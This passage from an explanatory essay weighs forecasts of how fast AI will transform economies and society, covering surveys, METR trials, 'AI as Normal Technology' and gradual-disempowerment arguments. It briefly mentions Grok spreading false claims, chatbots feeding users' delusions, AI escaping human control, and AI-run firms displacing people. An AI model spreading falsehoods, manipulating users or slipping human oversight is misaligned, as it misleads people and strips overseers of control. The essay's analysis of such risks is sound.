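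A century of progress in a decade might also fall short of what Cotra describes. If progress ran at ten times its present pace from 2035 to 2050, the world would make 150 years of progress. At 2 per cent growth a year, output per person rises about 20-fold in 150 years. That is more than the low estimate of growth since foraging (14-fold) but well below the high one (64-fold). Cotra's forecast is more likely to come true if AI brings 300 years of progress in a decade, as in the conservative scenario, and if factories can make goods from new designs as fast as AI produces the designs.

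### Why experts disagree a thousandfold

Well-informed people disagree widely about how much AI will speed up economic growth. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said estimates range from 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 1,000 per cent a year or more. Both sides have discussed their reasons at length without coming much closer to agreement.

Cotra thinks the two camps start from different stretches of history. People who expect little change look at the richest economies over the past 100 to 150 years, which grew by about 2 per cent a year while electricity, television, computers and the internet arrived. None of these inventions raised the growth rate for long, so AI may be the next invention that keeps it at 2 per cent. People who expect rapid change look back thousands of years. Cotra puts growth in 3000 BCE at perhaps 0.1 per cent a year, close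 to the 0.08 per cent implied by Hanson's farming era. Growth has sped up many times over since then. This camp explains the acceleration, as Kremer did, by the feedback between population and ideas.

Each side also has an explanation for the other's mistake. Sceptics say that enthusiasts have always predicted a revolution and overlooked the many things that slow it down. Enthusiasts say that sceptics assume bottlenecks will hold growth near 2 per cent, when the specific bottlenecks they name might only reduce it from 1,000 per cent to a rate that is still extraordinary.

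Neither historical record settles the disagreement. The steady 2 per cent comes from a period when inventions made workers more productive but could not replace them in most jobs, so it is weak evidence about a technology that could. The longer record is more relevant to such a technology, but Garfinkel found the ancient data very unreliable. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI and robots will be able to do nearly all human work or will be unable to do some essential part of it.

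Beneath the dispute, the two sides also partly agree on how fast change should come. According to Cotra, people who fear AI often expect it to overturn society within a few years or less, and want the change to take about ten. Many who want to speed AI up expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like that to take 35.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Economists' forecasts test whether the disagreement is about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with unusually accurate records ("superforecasters"), between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in 2050.

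The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI would outperform all software engineers and run businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots would do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave this a 14 per cent chance. If it happened, they expected growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 1 and 7 per cent. AI experts expected 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Even 7 per cent growth every year until 2050 would make the economy only five times larger.

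So most of these economists would reject the growth that Cotra's comparison seems to require, even if they accepted her view of AI and robots. Some said that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, or that power stations and data centres take years to build. Others noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some also thought that growth would suffer if many people left the workforce, though in the scenario robots would already do most of those people's jobs faster. A few doubted that US output would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

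AI researchers are more open to a sudden acceleration. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them how fast technology would progress after machines reach human level. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. These estimates have hardly changed since 2016. But if human-level AI arrived in 2033, the thirty years would end in 2063, so most of these researchers could be right even if Cotra's date is too early.

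### Does AI make programmers faster?

Cotra wants more evidence from places where people already use AI heavily, beginning with software. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

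METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Programmers | Change in time taken when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

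The later figures probably understate the benefit, because AI had become so useful that the experiment was hard to run. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off.

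METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results in May. The workers estimated that AI had made them about three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people spend the time they save on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people had misjudged this before, reported the smallest gains. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

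Records of actual work suggest the same. The research group Epoch AI studied 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and estimated how many hours of effort each day's work represented. The share of days representing at least 24 hours of effort rose from 0.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI cautions that nobody knows how long the same work would have taken these people without AI.

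All this suggests that in about a year, AI went from giving many programmers little or no help to helping them substantially. But it is still assisting people, whereas Cotra's sequence needs AI that can do the research with almost no people involved. A company whose programmers work twice as fast still has to wait for them to decide what to build and check the results.

### Forecasters who have been too slow

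Cotra is also enthusiastic about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Panel members make specific predictions and explain their reasons, so that others can check over time whose view of the world is more accurate.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave these average chances:

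| AI's importance by 2040 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Comparable to electricity | 35% |
| Comparable to agriculture | 24% |
| Comparable to the rise of humans | 11% |

Experts therefore saw about a one in three chance that AI would match or exceed agriculture in importance to society within 14 years. Superforecasters gave nearly the same estimate. Both groups had raised their estimates since the previous summer, while the public's had hardly changed. Cotra's view is less of an outlier here than in the survey of economists, perhaps because this question was about importance rather than output.

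The answers are hard to reconcile with the same experts' forecasts about AGI. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert gave only a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039. Either many experts think AI could rival agriculture's impact without reaching this level, or they have not fully considered how the two forecasts fit together.

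Forecasters have so far tended to underestimate AI progress. LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey had closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. However, these forecasts concern what AI can do, and a forecaster who underestimated that might still be right about economic growth.

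### Famous proofs and ordinary productivity

The gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects was wide at the end of 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's first report, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That question had been open since the late 1970s.

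The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, on the government's revised estimate. That is faster than the economists expected even under rapid AI progress, but it covers only one quarter, and part of the growth came from spending on AI itself. Building a data centre adds to output even if its computers never do anything useful. Productivity is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double.

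This contrast fits what MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted, since mathematics needs no laboratory and should be among the first fields to speed up. It also fits the sceptics' view that remarkable inventions barely show in the growth figures. Cotra does not expect growth to rise sharply until AI can direct robots and factories, so ordinary productivity in 2026 is only weak evidence against her. The proofs make the first step of her sequence more likely, but they are little evidence that AI will be able to direct robots and factories. To get evidence on that, she would like to find a solar panel factory that has thoroughly adopted AI and measure how much faster it makes panels.

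## AI as normal technology: the forecast of slower change

In April 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities keep growing quickly. They expect factories like the one Cotra wants to study to be slow to appear.

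Narayanan and Kapoor still expect a large change. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, and *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. That would make AI radically transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, so the dispute with Cotra is mostly about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to describe what comes later. They write that people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

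### From the laboratory to everyday work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. The legal review site Jotwell uses a law firm to illustrate their argument, and the table extends that example.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A company trains a better language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots | Unsolved research problems |
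| Products | Another company uses the model to build a legal research tool | Making the tool reliable enough for real cases |
| Early adoption | Lawyers learn when to trust the tool | Habit, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Firms change how they charge clients and train staff, and courts change their rules | Many people have to agree |

A better model speeds up some of these stages much more than others. Self-driving cars took longer to develop than their makers expected because they must also cope with rare events, such as a box falling off a lorry, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). Adaptation is the least predictable stage. American air traffic controllers, for example, still use mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

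Some gains may also cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, neither side is better off and the case may take just as long. Because limits like these lie outside AI systems, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could remove them by improving its own design.

### What "normal" means

In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Many readers had taken it to mean that little would happen. They also wrote that AI's effects on society in three to five years were "anyone's guess", even if its abilities stopped improving. Few people foresaw that chatbots would become companions or feed some users' delusions, and the AI manipulation of elections that many people predicted would come soon had not happened on the scale they feared.

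Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI technology is easier to predict than its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted what AI would be like in 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the effects on society, which he has acknowledged.

An article in Prospect supports much of the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" but objects to the word "normal". Engineers understand how electricity behaves, but AI can behave strangely. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok spent about a day answering unrelated questions with false claims about South Africa. The objection to the label is fair, but strange behavior doesn't rule out the slow spread that the paper forecasts.

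### Their position in 2026

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation, STABL, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and say that institutions need "serious reforms". They disagree both with company leaders who expect AI to overcome every obstacle and with people who want to protect existing professions and rules from it. Clinical trials, for example, take years, so AI that discovers drugs faster might not cure patients much sooner. The three researchers therefore ask how regulators could make trials faster.

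They have also become more interested in whether AI could automate AI research, which the 2025 essay hardly discussed. In their guide, they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved this, and Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern. Measuring progress towards automated AI research is the first item on STABL's research agenda. In early tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI systems.

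Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. The AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, released later that month, fits this view, because a computer can check a proof. But the gap could close, and then the delay in adoption would matter less for AI research, because a laboratory can change how it works without waiting for the rest of society.

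### Why electric factories took forty years

The best-known example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

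A factory of the 1880s usually had one large steam engine, which turned long iron shafts below the ceilings. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. They arranged machines to suit the shafts, even when this meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth. The shafts had to turn even when only one machine was in use, and a repair could stop a whole floor.

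At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but hardly changed the work. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. A fault then stopped one machine instead of many, and factories could spread out on one floor under a light roof, with machines arranged in the order of the work and overhead cranes to move heavy parts.

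An owner often needed a new building to get these benefits, even though the old one still worked. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design for it. The new layout spread first in fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway. Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the difference.

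In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) also compares AI to electricity, which he says the United States took 40 years to distribute in the best way. He expects strong AI to take less time, but calls it "very, very, very wrong" to think that it will take only a year or two, as some people he knows at the AI company Anthropic do.

Cowen has good reason to expect a shorter delay, because AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity required new wiring in their homes. But firms still have to reorganise their work rather than just add an AI assistant to their old procedures, much as factory owners had to remove their drive shafts as well as buy electric motors.

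### How much people use AI

More than a billion people, about one in eight, now use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by distinguishing access from use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but by their account it had only about 200 million a year later. In his slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites a survey that found 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

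Professional use has also grown more slowly than headlines suggest. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but many used it for routine work such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that it employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016.

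Most of these figures date from 2025 or earlier, before programmers came to depend on AI as heavily as METR later found. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples partly undermines their case. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on a given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically. The slow uptake was largely due to a flaw in the product, which OpenAI fixed in a single release, rather than to people being slow to change their habits.

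### The argument from weak links

Economists have a more general reason to expect a delay. Suppose a consultant takes ten hours to prepare a report, five on interviews and five on writing. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, each report takes five and a half hours, so the consultant can produce 1.8 times as many. Even if AI makes the writing instantaneous, each report still takes five hours of interviews, so output can at most double.

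More generally, if a share p of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − p)

If AI made 90 per cent of all work instantaneous, output per person could grow at most tenfold, and at 99 per cent the limit would be a hundredfold. Output per person has grown between 14-fold and 64-fold since foraging. To match that growth, AI would have to make 93 per cent of all work instantaneous at the low end of the range and more than 98 per cent at the high end.

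Economists call the slow steps weak links. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to calculate. In earlier work with the economists Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he applied the argument to research. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on that work to explain why automating most research tasks has a very different effect from automating all of them. It also points out that television sets and food have become cheap, while health care and education, which need more human labour, take up a growing share of spending.

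In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model the American economy and estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. Growth therefore came mainly from handing tasks over to machines that kept getting better. AI continues this process, but the tasks people still do are weak links that hold back total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports the model's result that output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040, which is less than 0.3 per cent a year over 14 years, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

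But Jones thinks growth could well accelerate if AI and robots can do every task, though the vast majority of weak links must be automated first. In the model's fastest case, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from a blogger who heard Jones speak, predicts earlier automation than Jones assumes and therefore growth of at least 30 per cent. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, because it shows how much the remaining human tasks matter but not how long they will remain.

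People can also remove a slow step instead of speeding it up. Electric motors, for example, made the drive shafts in old factories unnecessary. A consultant's client might decide that it no longer needs the interviews or the report. A list of today's bottlenecks therefore probably overstates the delay, though some steps, such as waiting to see whether a patient recovers, are hard to remove.

Because of weak links, the dangers of AI could arrive before most of its benefits. Jones points out that someone who damages one link can break the whole chain, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, also acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

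### Jack Clark's question

AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. For example, AI can connect new software to a company's old records, train staff and draft new procedures. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a company trying to work this way. Clark's newsletter printed the lecture in *Import AI 458*.

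Clark came back from about three months of parental leave to find that some colleagues no longer wrote any code. They gave the work to AI and checked the results. In one experiment, a single researcher set initial directions for a team of nine AI agents and left them to do the research. Clark said that work at Anthropic changed radically every three or four months, and that a company of 4,000 people felt more like one of 40,000. He challenged his audience to tell him how the world stays normal.

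Anthropic is close to the easiest possible case for adopting AI, because it is a young company that makes software and its staff know AI unusually well. Clark, who has a financial stake in AI's success, said in his lecture that even there, people were moving into checking AI's work and often slowed it down. He complained that much of the rest of the world was in denial about what AI could already do. If he is right, the world could stay fairly normal for some time because most organisations are slow to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

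Slow organisations might not matter if new ones replaced them. Clark predicted that by November 2027 companies run entirely by AI would have revenues of tens of millions of dollars. The electricity case gives this idea some support, because industries that were building new plants adopted the new layout first.

New firms would still start from a tiny base. A thousand automated companies with revenues of $50 million each would take in $50 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of the size of the American economy. Starting in 2028, their share would reach half the economy in about 2036 if it doubled every year, or in the early 2050s if it doubled every three years. A software company with no staff might grow at the faster rate, but an automated hospital would need a licence, a building and patients who trusted it.

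Clark's boldest claim is that work which used to take ten years would take one. This depends on AI improving itself, which he thought could begin within two years. His most conservative forecast, without self-improvement, was that large parts of the economy would go through "profound changes in the coming years". Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this conservative forecast.

### Is there a middle ground?

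*The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (Dickens, 2026) argues that moderate forecasts are inconsistent. Dickens was writing for animal welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AI to make meat grown from cells cheap while the same farm lobbies persuade the same regulators to ban it. He argues that AGI could do everything people do, including campaigning and making policy, so it would transform politics as well as technology.

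He also expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, which leaves two plausible futures. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a natural limit or people choose to stop it, or the world fills with things like digital minds and spacecraft that copy themselves. He sees "no plausible middle ground" in which transformative AI arrives but factory farming survives.

Dickens is right that it is inconsistent to assume AI can outthink every scientist without explaining why it could not also outthink a lobbyist. He also points out that predicting no change in governments is still a prediction.

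But his conclusion is too strong. Technologies advance unevenly, so a world can be very strange in some ways and familiar in others. One commenter on his essay observed that someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in people's pockets but no human spaceflight beyond the Moon. What people want will also still shape the world if they stay in control. Another commenter noted that many people want food that seems natural and might refuse lab-grown meat however cheap it became.

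Dickens also says that if AI stopped at the level of a person in the top 1 per cent, unemployment would still approach 100 per cent. That would require enough computers and robots to do everyone's work, and customers and governments willing to let them. Both could happen eventually, but AI's abilities alone don't guarantee either. His argument is stronger as a claim about the eventual effects of very capable AI than as a forecast for 2030 or 2040.

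Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against looking for a compromise between their view and *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different ideas of how technology changes society. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale". Cowen nonetheless holds a consistent middle position. He accepts that AI will be very powerful and that people will have to rebuild every institution, and expects this to take between two and forty years.

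### What to look for by 2030

Economic growth will be a weak test of rapid change by 2030. Suppose American growth is 2 per cent in 2026 and the rate then rises by the same proportion every year. If it reached Bayesian Investor's figure of 30 per cent in 2040, it would be only about 4.3 per cent in 2030. If it reached 13 per cent, Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, it would be about 3.4 per cent in 2030. The American economy already grew at a 4.3 per cent annual rate in one quarter of 2026, so a single good year would prove little. Several years of rising growth in output per hour would be much stronger evidence.

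Both sides expect more users and more famous proofs, so these will not settle the question either. Changes in how people and firms work would be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid dated scenarios, so the slow column below is inferred from their argument.

| Area | If change is slow | If change is fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI does most of the checkable work, but people choose the problems and judge the results | AI designs its own successors, which Clark expects by December 2028 |
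| Companies | Most firms use AI but keep much of their old structure | Firms with almost no staff take business from established ones in several industries |
| Physical work | Robots work mainly in warehouses and other controlled places | Robots do useful work alongside builders and plumbers, which Clark expects from April 2028, and begin to run factories |
| Medicine | AI proposes many more drugs, but testing them takes about as long as now | Regulators accept much faster tests, and new drugs reach patients years sooner |

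The robots in Cotra's forecast might not be ready until 2035, so slow progress in factories by 2030 would not refute it. It would be stronger evidence against her forecast if AI still could not manage a research project without people by 2030. AI that designed its own successors would meet the condition under which Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework might fail. To defend it, they would then have to show that hospitals, courts and factories were still changing slowly.

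Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, a narrower claim that people can already test. They think good teams are already close to the best possible accuracy. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie, though the professionals had been well ahead in the spring of 2025. If AI has a clear lead by 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor will have underestimated how far it could surpass people, but they could still be right about how slowly organisations change.

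## Life when human work is no longer needed

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Cotra mainly about how quickly AI will change society. A separate question is whether the completed change would differ in kind from the shifts to farming and industry. The best reason to think it would is that people kept the same basic role through both earlier shifts. Foragers became farmers, and farmers became factory hands and clerks, but people still did the work, fought the wars and made the decisions. AI and robots that did all of this better than people could end that role. This could happen with little economic growth, as could the change Harari forecasts in who will be in charge.

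### Five assumptions that could fail

The programmer Steve Newman, who co-created the software that became Google Docs, has made this case in two essays. In *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* (2023), he wrote that life may change as much in the next 50 years as in the past 100,000, though he thinks forecasts of massive change within a few years are unrealistic. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that AI and robots able to do nearly everything people do would overturn five assumptions behind today's economics and politics.

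| Assumption | Why it has held so far | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is scarce | Owners can build more factories, but the number of workers grows slowly | Factories could make the workers too |
| Skills are slow to copy | A person needs years of training | Anyone with enough computers could duplicate a skilled AI in seconds |
| Change waits for people | Workers must retrain, and they have preferences of their own | Owners could move AI to a new task at once |
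| Most output meets people's needs | Workers need food and want comfortable lives | Robots could devote most output to research |
| Resources come from Earth | People are hard to keep alive in space | Robots could mine asteroids |

To illustrate how these changes might combine, Newman imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. Their number doubles every year until 2065 and every six months after that. By 2075, after 30 doublings, there are about ten trillion robots, and as many AI systems doing research.

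Nobody lives on Ceres, so the robots need no building permits and take nobody's job. On Earth, change would still have to wait for people wherever the purpose of the work is to serve them, as in hospitals and schools, because AI cannot replace the patients or pupils. A machine economy might therefore advance much faster than the human society beside it, leaving people marginal in much the way Hanson expects.

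Newman thinks people would also lose their part in decisions, even if they kept their titles. A company might launch a product at two in the morning, and a minute later its rival's customers might have their AI systems demand a response from the rival. By the time the rival's chief executive woke up, AI assistants would have prepared the options and recommended one. An executive who ignored good advice and failed would have to explain why, so most would learn to accept the advice. After some years they might lose the skill to decide for themselves.

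### Why rulers have needed people

In the political part of his argument, Newman notes that powerful people have always depended on others. The richest person needs somebody to cook and repair machines, and a dictator needs loyal bodyguards. These workers and guards can strike, desert or rebel, which he calls the ultimate check on power. If AI did their work, their labour would lose its economic value and they would have only what they owned.

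Being needed has often failed to protect people from mistreatment, because it gives workers power only if they can refuse to work. British cotton mills depended on enslaved people in the American South, who had no say in how their owners treated them.

People can also have power without being useful in this way. Pensioners do little paid work and few could fight in a war, yet British governments raise the state pension every year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. Cowen thinks this is a terrible policy but says voters love it. Pensioners can vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well in a state that didn't need any of its voters to work or fight.

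### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from rulers to the whole of society. It argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system plotting to seize it.

People now influence institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Because people earn money by working and then spend it, businesses mostly make what people want. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Communities that held very destructive beliefs tended to fail, and the beliefs disappeared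 with them. AI systems could spread such beliefs without depending on a human community.

Competition would drive the change, because a company that insisted on human decisions might lose to faster rivals, and a country with a human army might fear its neighbours. If people lost control in one area, they would also find it harder to keep control elsewhere. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying to replace more of them. Some remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would escape poverty but would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

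Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people might stay rich while controlling less and less of the economy. If human income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share would fall from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. AI systems might spend the rest on projects of no value to anyone. In absolute disempowerment, companies run by AI would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford to live, despite the economy's enormous output.

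The best existing evidence of how governments might treat citizens whose work they don't need comes from rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. These governments need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive such a windfall. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its citizens still pay taxes and staff the government.

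### Would everyone lose power?

The researcher Tom Davidson rejects much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that human wages would disappear, but points out that people would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, competition among easily copied AI workers might keep those wages very low, and governments could tax what they earned.

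Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control by accident, since they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. He guesses that if engineers learn to make AI do what its users intend, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI that had escaped human control.

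This would be little comfort to most people, who own too little to live on. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay that disputes the same objection, notes that only 7 per cent of American income tax returns include any income from rent, and that most people who report it could not live on it. Ownership also depends on courts and police. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but in a world without jobs they could not.

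Owners and rulers can also lose real control while formally keeping it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends the money. The parallel is limited, because Parliament took this power from earlier monarchs through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, so they knew they were losing it.

Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Whether it is good depends on whose aims the AI serves. A government's AI could serve the president, the state as an institution or the public, and each would lead to a different kind of country.

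He also suggests dealing with the problems as they emerge, since gradual change leaves time to respond. But people can object most effectively while others still need their work, so if they wait for clear evidence, they could lose their best means of acting on it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would act sooner. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, such as people organising against it. People also respond to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the expectation that AI will replace workers could cause serious conflict before AI can replace them.

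People seem likely to resist, as the Luddites and the Captain Swing rioters did, though neither group stopped the machines for long. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow. Resistance would be most likely to succeed early on, when a strike could still close a port or a power station.

### Losing jobs and losing the need for effort

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do with their lives if they avoided all these dangers, kept control of AI and shared the wealth. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort has no practical use.

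According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". People without jobs could still do useful things for themselves, such as exercising to stay healthy or studying to learn a language. In "deep redundancy", these activities lose their practical purpose too, because tiny robots could condition your muscles while you slept and AI could edit a new language directly into your brain. Bostrom also considers a world in which AI is better than people at bringing up children, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*.

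Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as the easier problem. He proposes a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts, whereas schools now prepare them for work. Deep redundancy is harder, because someone might ask why they should practise the piano when technology could give them the skill overnight.

One of his answers is that life could contain so much pleasure and beauty that it would be worth living even with less meaning. Another is "artificial purpose", in which people or AI systems set challenges for their own sake. The Independent gives the example of climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do. An easier way to get a result evidently does not make every challenge pointless. People have kept climbing Everest since a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005, and they still play chess though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

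Deep redundancy might also be less complete than it sounds, because some acts matter only if a particular person does them. The Independent mentions making a gift by hand for someone you love. Similarly, a father can't attend his daughter's wedding by sending a robot, even one that is wittier and more attentive than he is.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must add something good to the world. On his view, a person whose effort changed nothing would not have a meaningful life. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against rival theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Someone who most wants to cure a disease or feed a family might find appreciation a poor substitute for doing these things.

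### Will people still love, play and work?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that people in the 2030s would still love their families, be creative, play games and swim in lakes. He also expected the decade to be wildly different from any earlier time in other important ways.

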